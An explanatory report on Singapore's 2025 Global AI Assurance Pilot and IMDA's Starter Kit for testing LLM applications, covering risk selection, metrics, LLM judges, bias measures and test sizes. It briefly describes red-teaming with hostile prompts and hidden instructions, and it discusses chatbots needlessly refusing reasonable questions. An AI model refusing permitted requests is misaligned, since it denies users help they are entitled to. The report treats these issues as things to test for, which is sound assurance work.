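# Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot and Starter Kit for Testing Generative AI Applications

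## How the pilot paired AI users with outside testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025 and brought together 17 organisations with products based on generative AI and 16 firms that specialise in testing such products. Most of the products relied on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates text in response to a prompt. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that leads Singapore's digital development, organised the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. "Assurance" here means assessing an AI system and giving other people evidence of how far they can trust it.

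*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's main report on the pilot, explains why the organisers ran it. They believed generative AI could do a great deal of good if companies and public bodies adopted it at scale, but that this would require products to be much better and more reliable than the general-purpose models inside them. They considered existing work on model safety necessary but not enough to get products to that level. They therefore had an economic interest in testing as well as a protective one, because they saw unreliable products as an obstacle to adoption.

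### Testing a model and testing an application

An LLM application is a product built around an LLM, with its own instructions, data sources and filters. Researchers and AI companies have mostly tested the model alone, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a defined scoring method. The AI Verify Foundation argued that a deployer, the organisation that puts an application into use, needs more information than these tests can provide, because of context and complexity.

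Context matters because the same error does more damage in some applications than in others. A healthcare application may need to avoid almost all hallucination (fabricated or wrong output), while some is acceptable in an internal helpdesk for employees. Complexity also matters because an application connects the LLM to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection adds a possible point of failure.

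An application at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, illustrates both. It reads the free text of colonoscopy reports and of laboratory reports on tissue samples, and writes the doctor a summary that includes a recommendation on follow-up. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the application must extract eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and its recommendation must follow a set of American clinical guidelines. It used a fine-tuned version of Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, which the hospital accessed through a government platform.

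A general benchmark of Claude could not have shown whether the hospital's application counted polyps correctly in reports full of local abbreviations. A standard score for summary quality could also mislead. The AI Verify Foundation pointed out that such a score may give equal weight to every claim in the source text, whereas one wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. The application could also go wrong in either extracting the facts or applying the guidelines, and an error in one step did not always show up in the other. SoftServe, the consulting company that tested the application, found cases where the recommendation was right although some of the extracted facts were wrong.

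Resaro, another of the pilot's testers, made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, which reports that the same LLM could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on how the system prompted it and on the subject matter. Resaro sells tests of applications and gave no figures for this, so the remark is weaker evidence than a published experiment would be. It does fit the hospital's case, where much depended on the prompt and the guidelines. Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's executive director, considered the stakes "much higher" in real-life uses than in chatbots and personal productivity tools, according to *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025).

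### The organisers and their 2024 framework

IMDA released a testing tool called AI Verify for an international pilot in May 2022. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, it then set up the AI Verify Foundation to draw on open-source developers around the world, because the technology of testing was still immature. The Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions. The fifth, "Testing and Assurance", separates how to test from who should do it. The Foundation expected outside testers to begin with the benchmarks that developers already used, and hoped that standards bodies would later codify the mature parts of testing. It also wanted a pool of qualified, independent testing firms and "eventually" a scheme to accredit them. Most of this concerned models, and the pilot took up the same two questions for applications.

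### Timeline, aims and rules

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the pilot on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes two other projects she presented there: a joint exercise with Japan on whether LLM safeguards work in ten languages, and a report on cultural bias in four LLMs. Unlike the pilot, both projects tested models.

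The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* scheduled expressions of interest for February, testing for March and April, and drawing lessons for May. Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State, presented the findings at a technology summit in Singapore on 29 May. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced a draft of the Starter Kit, a voluntary testing guide that draws on the pilot, the same day. In July the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

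The Foundation set three target outcomes for the pilot. It wanted material for future standards on the technical testing of generative AI applications. It also wanted to lay the groundwork for an assurance market by making more organisations aware of how outside testing could help them and by preparing for accreditation. Finally, it wanted to influence what developers of testing software built next, including those working on its own open-source tool, Project Moonshot. The organisers designed the pilot around these outcomes, none of which required a verdict on any single application.

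Five ground rules governed entry:

1. The application uses at least one LLM or multimodal model (a model that also handles images, audio or video).
2. The application is live, or its owner intends it to go live. Proofs of concept do not qualify.
3. The exercise consists of technical testing. Checks on whether an organisation follows the right internal processes fall outside it.
4. The tester examines the application, and not just the model underneath.
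5. The tester is a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The fifth rule is fairly weak on independence because it requires a separate organisation but sets no conditions on fees or earlier dealings between the two sides. Some participants formed their own pairs, while the Foundation matched others. A deployer that chooses its own tester still gets an outside view, but readers have less reason to assume the two are independent than if a third party had chosen the tester.

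### Who took part

About half of the 33 organisations were from Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 17 applications covered ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology.

Fifteen of the 16 testing firms worked directly with a deployer, and the remaining one, Ragas, gave support and expert advice. Some firms tested more than one application. AIDX worked on three, and Resaro and the professional services firm PwC worked on two each. Two applications had two testers. The term "deployer" is a little loose, because five of the 17 were companies that meant to install their product at business clients. In those cases, the organisation that decided with the tester which risks mattered was not the one that would use the product day to day.

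Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, entered AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and similar topics. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes four parts: a filter on incoming questions, a search through curated airport information, an LLM that writes the reply, and a final check on that reply. Having an LLM answer from retrieved documents is a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, attacked the chatbot with hostile prompts, and Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated conversations with ordinary customers. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with the bare LLMs on its own leaderboard, but the comparison was limited because a chatbot with search and filters differs considerably from a model alone. The airport also had no standard pass mark to use, because the industry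 had no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot.

Other pairs dealt with decisions that the public never sees. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, has a tool that scores job candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. Hiring managers see the scores but candidates do not, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025). Fairly AI tested the tool for bias by sex and race, among other things. Resaro tested Tookitaki's FinMate, which drafts case narratives for investigators of suspected money laundering and answers their questions. FinMate is meant to shorten investigations, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025). Parasoft tested an assistant that software engineers at the technology company NCS use to restructure code.

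Twelve of the applications were for people inside an organisation, most of them specialists, and five were for customers or citizens. Twelve, not necessarily the same ones, had a human in the loop, meaning that a person took part in the workflow alongside the application. The AI Verify Foundation noted that people were still heavily involved in the other five, but outside the immediate workflow.

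Nine of the 17 applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to a limited group of users, and one was still in testing. The Foundation's count of 16 applications "live in production" is generous because it includes those seven.

Most of the applications used an LLM for several purposes at once:

| Use of the LLM | Applications (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | 15 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 13 |
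| Extracting data from unstructured sources | 12 |
| Chatbot with conversations of several turns | 10 |
| Classification or recommendation | 8 |
| Translation | 6 |
| Directing an agentic workflow | 3 |

The typical entry was thus a tool that summarizes documents for staff. Only three applications used an LLM to direct an agentic workflow, in which software carries out a series of steps with some independence. The pilot is much more useful for testing document assistants than for testing agents.

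### What the pilot is evidence of

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. They said they were focusing on how each deployer saw its risks, how the testers designed and ran tests for those risks, and what both sides learned. This follows from the pilot's aims, since workable methods are more useful for a future standard than one hospital's error rate. Keeping the results private from the organisers probably also helped with recruitment, as a bank may hesitate to let a government agency see where its software fails. The organisers kept this arrangement for the successor programme. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results go to IMDA, the Foundation or another regulator only if a participant explicitly asks for that.

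As a result, readers can learn little from the pilot about how safe or accurate the 17 applications were. The published case study on the hospital, for instance, describes how the tests were set up and gives some general observations, but the scores remain confidential to the hospital and SoftServe. Participants who did discuss outcomes spoke in general terms. Resaro wrote that its work on FinMate had helped to catch hallucinations and confirm that the controls were "airtight", but that account gives no error rate, and readers have no way to check the claim.

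Even open results would not have represented generative AI in business at large, because the participants were volunteers. An organisation willing to let an outsider test its product is probably more careful than average, or more confident in what it has built. The counts above therefore describe only these 17 applications. The pilot also did not follow similar applications that went without outside testing, so it cannot show whether the testing made a product better. Nor did it have two firms run the same test on the same application to see whether they agreed. AskMax had two testers, but PRISM Eval examined how the chatbot responded to attack, while Guardrails AI examined hallucination, toxic speech and needless refusals.

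The pilot documents which risks deployers put first, which kinds of test the testing firms chose, and what held up the work. Its 17 real cases across ten industries are useful for answering these questions, and more so because the testers had to work within the limits that organisations impose.

In five of the 17 cases, participants reported that confidentiality, privacy or security constraints had made testing harder. These constraints restricted the testers' access to relevant data, to the instructions that steer the LLM and sometimes to the application itself. Three deployers remained anonymous. One of them is a wealth management institution whose application gives its relationship managers investment insights. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025) lists access to the application's components as one of the challenges of the test. Some testers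 also did not want to reveal too much about their proprietary methods, especially for adversarial tests, or about the internal structure of the applications. The AI Verify Foundation took these concerns into account when it drafted the main report.

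## What the testers did and what they learned

Each deployer and its tester had to choose a risk to test, a metric, test data, and an evaluator to score the output. An evaluator can be a person, a fixed rule, a statistical measure or another model. These choices took so long that the pairs had limited time left to run the tests, according to the main report by the AI Verify Foundation (2025). The Foundation drew four recommendations from the 17 cases: test what matters, do not expect ready-made test data, look inside the application, and use LLMs as judges only with care. It also found that human experts were essential throughout.

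### Deciding what to test

Inaccuracy was the most common risk, in 15 of the 17 applications. This category includes answers that are incomplete or not robust, such as those that change when the question stays the same. Content safety was a risk in nine applications, as were breaches of regulations or compliance rules specific to the use case. Reputational damage and unfair bias were risks in five each, security and inappropriate disclosure of data in three each, and inadequate transparency in one.

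The Foundation's chart separates the risks that the pairs tested from high-priority risks that they didn't test. The counts above appear to cover only the tested risks. If so, another two deployers gave inaccuracy high priority without testing it, which would make it a priority for all 17. Two more deployers would have given high priority to use-case rules, and one more to content safety, without testing them.

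Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, thought knowing which tests to run was harder than running them. Public lists of generative AI risks are long, and even experts struggle to tell which entries apply to a given product. Many of the applications also automate work that nobody had automated before, so testers had few precedents for judging whether a result was good or bad. Most of the output is free text, and judging whether a summary is good enough is more subjective than checking whether a number is right.

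Some pairs started from a full list of risks and narrowed it down. PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how they mapped the pilot's risk areas onto the bank's own risk categories and kept two, internal compliance and trust. Other pairs, including those at Changi Airport, started from what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. The Foundation considered this approach faster but warned that the deployer may have to justify its choices afterwards.

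"Test what matters" also means leaving some tests out. The Singaporean bank UOB has a chatbot that uses companies' public disclosures to answer staff questions. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), UOB and PwC tested accuracy, robustness and completeness but not bias or transparency, partly because staff review the answers and can check them against the original documents. Skipping those tests is reasonable only if staff do check, which the pilot did not test.

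### Turning a risk into a metric

To measure bias in MIND Interview's hiring tool, Fairly AI created synthetic candidates who differed in sex, race or both, and gave them all the same interview answers. It then compared the tool's scores using impact ratios, which divide one group's rate of favourable results by the rate of the most favoured group. If 50% of the male profiles and 45% of the female profiles did well, the ratio for women would be 90%. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Fairly AI wanted a ratio of at least 80%, in line with its reading of a New York City law on automated hiring tools.

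Because the answers were identical, a consistent gap in scores could only come from the demographic details. The LLM's scores varied from run to run, so Fairly AI repeated the scoring and used statistics to work out how many runs it needed. However, real candidates from different groups may phrase their answers differently, and a test with identical answers cannot detect whether a tool penalises some ways of speaking.

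At Changi Airport, one concern was that the AskMax chatbot would refuse reasonable questions. The metric was the percentage of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and answerable from its documents. Because this is a percentage of refusals rather than of all requests, a chatbot that refused only three questions in a thousand, all of them wrongly, would score 100%, although few travellers would notice the problem.

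Refusals can also distort other metrics. When Verify AI tested a multinational insurer's public chatbot for road-safety advice, it found that many of the "errors" in the chatbot's accuracy scores were refusals, not false statements, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025). Overly strict filters, which block good questions, need a different fix from hallucinations, which give drivers wrong advice.

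"Faithfulness", a standard metric, can mean that the source supports a claim or only that the source does not contradict it. A chatbot that invents a shop its documents never mention passes only the second test. At UOB, PwC distinguished the two by splitting each answer into clauses and searching the source document for relevant passages. It counted a clause that conflicted with a passage as a contradiction, and a clause with no relevant passage as a hallucination. If the search misses the passage that supports a true clause, that clause will look like a hallucination.

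### Finding test data

The testers drew on four kinds of test data, and many combined several:

| Kind of test | Applications (of 17) | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation testing | 10 | Generating realistic or unusual requests to find rare failures |
| Data specific to the use case | 9 | Checking answers against known correct ones |
| Hostile red teaming | 7 | Probing for harmful output or leaks |
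| Benchmarks | 5 | Checking general risks such as toxic content |

The AI Verify Foundation wrote in its summary that the testers worked with use-case data most often, but simulation leads by ten to nine in its chart. The difference matters little, partly because the categories overlap. Several pairs used synthetic data as their use-case data, and simulation also relies on synthetic data.

Benchmarks were of little use for testing accuracy, because no public set of prompts covers a company's internal documents. They worked better for general risks. AIDX, for instance, used general content-safety benchmarks to test a health chatbot from Synapxe. Testers red-teamed internal applications as well as public chatbots. Vulcan checked whether a manufacturer's knowledge bot would reveal confidential material, since an employee could misuse it.

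In 13 of the 17 cases, participants named finding or generating suitable test data as a major challenge. Access to the application's interface or its speed caused trouble in five cases, and confidentiality also caused trouble in five. Difficulty seeing inside the application and getting access to experts were obstacles in four cases each. Three pairs struggled to get repeatable results.

The reasons for the shortage varied. UOB could not share its real questions or the answers its experts had approved, so PwC wrote new questions and answers based on ten arbitrarily chosen companies. PwC accepted that the results were only a proxy for how the deployed tool performs. Resaro had no client data for FinMate, the money-laundering assistant, so it had to build realistic, varied synthetic cases. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists 200 narratives in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with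 deliberate faults such as missing values or impossible ages.

Unique, a Swiss company, sells banks an assistant for investment research. QuantPi tested it on about 100 anonymised real samples and 100 modified copies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) reports that the results had low statistical significance because the sample was small. Privacy regulation had also stopped Unique from collecting attributes such as ethnicity, so the two companies could not test whether the assistant treated ethnic groups differently.

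Some testers also lacked local or specialist knowledge. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, gave AIDX a curated set of examples about religious, racial and cultural sensitivities, which AIDX used to generate more tests (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). At HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, the testing firm Knovel had to improve its data through repeated reviews by domain experts (AI Verify Foundation, *Productivity Co-pilot*, 2025).

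Most testers used a few hundred test cases, while PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, although a few needed hundreds. The case studies allow a rough comparison:

| Application and tester | Test data | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital, SoftServe | About 100 reports | About 30 hours in total |
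| Road-safety chatbot, Verify AI | About 160,000 queries | Deployer 8 hours, tester 38 |
| Unique, QuantPi | 200 samples | Deployer 12 hours, experts 4, tester 60 |
| AskMax, PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | Deployer 50 hours plus a developer's week, tester 50 |
| FinMate, Resaro | 400 narratives, 300 queries | Deployer 30 hours, tester 120 |
| UOB, PwC | Questions on 10 documents | Deployer 80 hours, tester 520 |
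| Standard Chartered, PwC | 20 initial client profiles, then more | Deployer 100 hours, tester 520 |

The number of test cases is a poor guide to the work involved. Verify AI had an LLM write 10,000 questions from the road-safety chatbot's source document, then used mostly automated methods to add 100,000 questions on safe driving more broadly and 50,000 hostile ones. PwC ran far fewer tests for Standard Chartered but had to turn the bank's own requirements into checks one by one. Staff copied prompts into UOB's chatbot by hand because the bank worried about slowing down other tools on the same infrastructure. The pairs that disclosed their charges for using LLMs reported small amounts, such as QuantPi's $3.60.

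### Looking inside the hospital's application

Changi General Hospital's summaries of colonoscopy and tissue reports are the pilot's clearest case for component testing, which checks individual parts inside the application. Output testing covers only what the whole application returns.

Before the pilot, the hospital scored its summaries with an open-source metric. It hoped to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary, so it needed a score that reliably matched an expert's judgement. A metric that weights every claim equally cannot guarantee this, because a summary with seven of its eight key facts right scores 87.5% whether the wrong one is a minor detail or the number of polyps.

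Averaging over many patients can hide even more. Suppose the application extracts eight facts from each of 100 patients' reports and makes 16 mistakes, each in a different report. It has extracted 98% of the facts correctly, but 16% of the patients have a summary with an error.

SoftServe therefore split the evaluation up. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application returned the eight facts in a fixed format. Hospital staff and medical experts had prepared the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised reports, and SoftServe put these into the same format. It could then add two checks to the existing one:

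1. A script compared each extracted fact with the expert's version. This shows which fact is wrong, and it catches a wrong polyp count even if the rest of the summary is excellent.
2. A second script applied the clinical guideline to the extracted facts as a decision tree, meaning a fixed series of if-then rules, and compared the result with the application's recommendation. This catches an LLM that has read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline.

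The first check matters even when the final recommendation is correct. The guideline uses several criteria, so two different sets of facts can lead to the same advice. This is probably why SoftServe found some correct recommendations alongside wrong facts. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would pass such a summary, although the same mistake could change the advice for another patient. SoftServe also checked whether the facts were consistent with each other. For example, if the application reports no adenomas (a type of polyp), it should not give a size for the largest one.

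These checks also had faults. The guideline script did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch could be the script's fault rather than the application's. SoftServe planned to check the experts' answers for consistency but did not do so during the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation reports that extracting facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting them all at once. However, its description suggests that the facts extracted one at a time were the expert reference, which would make the comparison circular. The sample was also small, and the pair suggested that measuring real-world accuracy would take about 1,000 examples.

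The hospital could still act on its results. SoftServe proposed that the application give a confidence score for each fact, send doubtful cases to a person, and show the source passage for each fact so that a reviewer could check it immediately.

Verify AI's experience supports the same recommendation. It saw only the road-safety chatbot's final answers, and did not know which LLM the insurer used or which passages the chatbot had retrieved. Hallucinations were frequent but hard to verify, and finding the cause of a failure was slow. QuantPi, by contrast, tested the search part of Unique's product separately, using measures such as how near the top of the results the first relevant passage appeared. A low score would suggest that the problem lay in the search rather than the LLM.

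Component testing takes more effort, and the Foundation recommended it mainly for high-stakes uses. The Foundation also considered it necessary for AI agents, where an error in one step can carry over into the next. The pilot offers limited support for the claim about agents, because only three applications had an agentic workflow and the Foundation took its main example from outside the pilot. But Advai found that knowing how Checkmate's fact-checking agent passed work between steps helped it design better hostile tests.

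### Using an LLM as the judge

At least 13 of the 17 cases used an LLM as a judge, and most testers combined it with another method. The AI Verify Foundation wrote that 14 testers used LLM judges, 13 used human reviewers and ten used fixed rules, but its table lists 13, 14 and nine applications, respectively.

The main argument for LLM judges is scale. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC UK, argued in a guest article for the main report that LLM judges come closer to human judgement on things like tone than older statistical measures do. They are also faster and cheaper than people and do not get tired. PwC sells testing tools built on LLM judges, so it has an interest in the argument. But its work for Standard Chartered shows the appeal. PwC turned the bank's requirements into a checklist and had an LLM decide whether each draft email met each item, such as avoiding language that sounds like a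 promise to the client. Experts scored a subset of the emails on the same criteria as a check.

Bates also said that an LLM judge depends heavily on its prompt and that its reasoning is hard to audit. It may also be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not observed this in its own work. The Foundation also warned of "silent failures", where a judge goes wrong without anyone noticing. Verify AI, which used LLM judges for nearly all of its scoring, called them "viable but unreliable without additional safeguards". Its safeguards included comparing judges with human annotators and relying on the most consistent judges.

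At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI needed three to four rounds of tuning to bring its automated judges into line with the criteria it had discussed with the airport, and then had people review a sample of the results, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The case studies on Changi Airport, Standard Chartered and the road-safety chatbot don't report how often the judges agreed with people. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that LLM judges are accurate, though it is good evidence that testers find them practical.

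Outside research gives some reason for caution about LLM judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted correct answers to see whether different scoring methods would detect the errors. Metrics from evaluation frameworks, such as the factual-correctness score in RAGAS, tracked the errors better than LLM judges did. The experiment did not measure agreement with people, so it is only partial evidence about whether LLM judges are reliable.

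A tester can also use an LLM for a narrower task than judging answers. For FinMate, Resaro used one only to extract amounts, dates, names and other facts from the assistant's answers. It then compared these with the correct facts using rules and text-similarity measures. The method required custom scripts because the answers had no consistent format. It also works only where a correct answer consists of checkable facts, so it would not help much in judging whether an email is engaging. The Foundation expected more testers to move to rules and smaller models as they scaled up, because these are cheaper and more transparent.

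### What the human experts had to do

The pairs needed subject-matter experts, such as doctors or wealth managers, to narrow down the risks, refine the metrics, label test data, check the automated evaluators and interpret the results. The Foundation found that organisations accepted this in theory but underestimated how much of the experts' time they would need. At the hospital, experts had to define a good summary for every likely scenario, and the pair then struggled to get them back to label new data each time the prompt improved. Standard Chartered and PwC also had limited access to experts, although only an expert could tell whether a fluent email was appropriate for a client.

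Shahul E.S., a co-founder of Ragas, gave advice on using this time well in a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation. He suggested judging each answer on one to three qualities, with a pass or fail where the boundary is clear. He also advised experts to write down why an answer fails, because their reasons can help improve an LLM judge. He recommended a convenient screen for reviewing answers, since the work is tedious.

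Automation reduced the number of answers experts had to read, but the testers still relied on experts to decide what counted as correct. Shameek Kundu of the Foundation thought the technology might improve, but said it was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to Singapore's Economic Development Board.

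## How the Starter Kit tells developers to test an application

After the pilot, participants asked for shared good practice, standards on what to test and how, a scheme for accrediting testers, and more automation. The AI Verify Foundation called the Starter Kit a first step towards meeting some of these requests. IMDA took comments on the May 2025 draft until 25 June, according to the foundation's *Resource Library*. The draft covered four risks, which the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs that try to override an application's safeguards).

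After more than 60 companies gave feedback, IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. This version added a fifth risk, bias in decision making. IMDA explained that more tools that make recommendations now use generative AI, though many still use older kinds of AI.

The kit is voluntary, although it also serves as a standard for accrediting testing firms. It is mainly used to test a finished application before release, alongside ordinary software tests. The developer chooses which risks to test for, sets thresholds, runs the tests, and then analyses the results.

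### Step 1: Choose the risks and set thresholds

IMDA uses the example of an internal medical chatbot to show how a developer chooses which risks to test for. The developer first lists the chatbot's intended uses, summarising medical histories and giving triage advice, and then checks each one against the five risks. A summary could leave out a key fact or invent a condition. Triage advice could be wrong, or could systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients. IMDA considers data leakage and adversarial prompts less of a concern because the chatbot is internal.

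That last judgement is debatable, because employees can misuse an internal tool and medical records are especially sensitive. IMDA partly addresses this by recommending a small, simple test even for risks the developer considers minor.

Developers who want a finer ranking can score each risk by severity and likelihood. Some factors on IMDA's list are easy to overlook. For example, fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards, and human review helps less when there is too much output to read properly. CREX, a start-up that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, chose its risks with guidance from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte. It ranked incorrect emissions figures as its top risk, but also worried that someone might manipulate the platform into reporting zero emissions.

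The developer should set thresholds before testing, so that nobody can change them after seeing the scores. IMDA calls absolute thresholds "hard-gates" and uses them where even rare failures are unacceptable or where a regulation sets a number. For illegal content, such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm, the application should have no failures on the benchmark. A pass means that the developer has fixed the known cases, but the application could still fail on a prompt outside the benchmark.

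Other thresholds are comparative, and might require the application to do at least as well as the people who used to do the work, a competing product, the underlying model or the application's own previous version. These thresholds are easier to set, but they are only as useful as the comparison. A new version can match the old one and still be poor, and most public leaderboards rank models rather than applications. For a novel application, IMDA lets developers base the threshold on a quick sample test. This is the weakest option, because a developer could choose a score that the application already reaches.

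Litmus is a testing service that GovTech (Singapore's Government Technology Agency) built for other government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers in categories such as security and political content. To pass, an application must give a minimum percentage of safe answers, 95% by default, and also meet some requirements that apply whatever its percentage. An application tested on all 1,600 prompts could give 80 unsafe answers and still meet the 95% threshold.

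IMDA justifies this tolerance by noting that most users are benign and that perhaps no application can resist every creative attack. The Litmus prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, so a 5% failure rate doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. However, an overall score can hide a cluster of failures. If the prompts were evenly split among four categories and all 80 unsafe answers fell into one, that category would be only 80% safe. Some failures, such as harmful specialist advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, require investigation even if they occur only once.

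### Step 2: Test the whole application, then its parts

The developer starts with output testing and then uses component testing to find the causes of problems. IMDA recommends these tests for the five risks:

| Risk | Output testing | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Check answers within the application's subject, and check that it declines questions outside it | Document search and the answers based on it |
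| Bias in decision making | Compare results between groups, or change one detail, such as sex, and see if the decision changes | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | Measure how often and how easily harmful content appears, and whether the application refuses reasonable requests | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Measure how often and how easily sensitive data comes out, and whether permitted requests still work | Input and output filters, system prompt |
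| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Measure resistance to attacks by the user, and to instructions hidden in material that the application reads | Input and output filters, system prompt |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the LLM. Testing reasonable requests matters because an application that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

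#### Measuring accuracy

A long answer can be partly right, so IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims. In its example, a shop's chatbot answers a question about wireless headphones. The answer contains five claims: the customer can get a refund, must return the headphones within 14 days, pays for shipping, will receive the full amount, and will receive it within five to seven business days.

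Suppose the customer really has 30 days and also needs a receipt, which the chatbot didn't mention. Then four of the chatbot's five claims are accurate, and a complete answer would contain six claims.

- Precision = accurate claims ÷ claims made = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%
- Completeness = accurate claims ÷ claims expected = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

When calculating completeness, the tester should count only accurate claims that match an expected one. Read literally, the formula would also count true but irrelevant claims. If the chatbot added two such claims about opening hours, it would have six accurate claims out of six expected, or 100%, even though it still had the deadline wrong and left out the receipt. Both measures also give every claim equal weight, which was the problem with the hospital's summaries in the pilot.

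If there are no expected answers, the tester can check whether the source documents support each claim. IMDA calls this "grounding". A summary that copies its source word for word would be perfectly grounded and complete, so IMDA suggests measuring conciseness as well.

#### Choosing a measure of bias

Tests that compare groups require the developer to decide what counts as fair, and different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 200 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 100 qualified applicants and group B has 50. The tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

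By that measure, which IMDA calls "equalised odds", the tool treats the groups equally. But it recommends 100 people from group A, of whom 80 are qualified, and 70 from group B, of whom 40 are. Its recommendations are therefore right 80% of the time for group A and 57% of the time for group B. The tool could not make these percentages equal and still satisfy equalised odds unless it never recommended an unqualified applicant or the groups had the same share of qualified applicants.

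IMDA's advice for testing a hiring tool depends partly on whether a person reviews its recommendations. If someone does, and the employer mainly wants to avoid missing good candidates, the employer can compare the share of qualified applicants that the tool recommends in each group. Without a reviewer, the employer may prefer to compare how often the tool's recommendations are right in each group.

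#### Finding the cause of a failure

A tester can examine a component on its own, or remove it and see how the application's results change. IMDA recommends component testing when the output is poor, but also sees value in it when the output looks fine, especially in high-stakes uses. An application can give a correct answer even though its search found irrelevant documents, but the next time its search fails this way, the answer may be wrong.

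IMDA compares RAG to an open-book exam. A student can get a question wrong by opening the wrong chapter or by misunderstanding the right one. To tell which kind of mistake an application made, the tester records the passages it retrieved for each question. IMDA suggests first checking whether the search found all the relevant passages, because LLMs tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant material but can't use a passage they never received.

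A filter can also fail because its cut-off is too high or because it doesn't detect the problem. Suppose a filter scores content from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If a harmful answer scores 0.7, a lower cut-off would catch it, but would probably block more harmless answers too. If the answer scores 0.1, the developer probably needs another filter.

### How many prompts are enough?

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases if the stakes are high. Probability theory shows what such a test can prove. If an application fails on a proportion p of requests, the chance that it passes n prompts in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to see at least one failure with confidence C therefore needs this many prompts:

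n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and representative of real use, and that the evaluator notices every failure.

IMDA states in a footnote, citing the pilot's main report, that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. The correct number is about 92,100. Running 10,000 prompts gives only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure. IMDA's figure would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes about 9,200 prompts, so the cause may be a misplaced decimal point.

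IMDA used the figure to argue that brute-force testing for rare failures may be impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. But a developer who took the footnote literally would place far too much trust in 10,000 passed tests.

The same formula shows what a tester can conclude from a test without any failures:

| Prompts, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
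|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Showing with 95% confidence that an application is 95% safe therefore takes 59 prompts without a failure, so a perfect score on 50 is not enough. Small tests are still useful for finding common problems, since 50 prompts have a 92% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of requests. The table's figures are too optimistic when the assumptions fail, as they often do in practice. For instance, 50 rewordings of one question reveal much less than 50 different questions.

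For rare failures, IMDA recommends adding red teaming, and possibly simulation testing. In the kit, red teaming includes harmless probing as well as hostile attacks. It can find a rare fault faster than random prompts because testers look for it deliberately. However, their prompts don't represent normal use, so the share that cause a failure can't be used to estimate how often the application fails for ordinary users.

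### Step 3: Analyse the results

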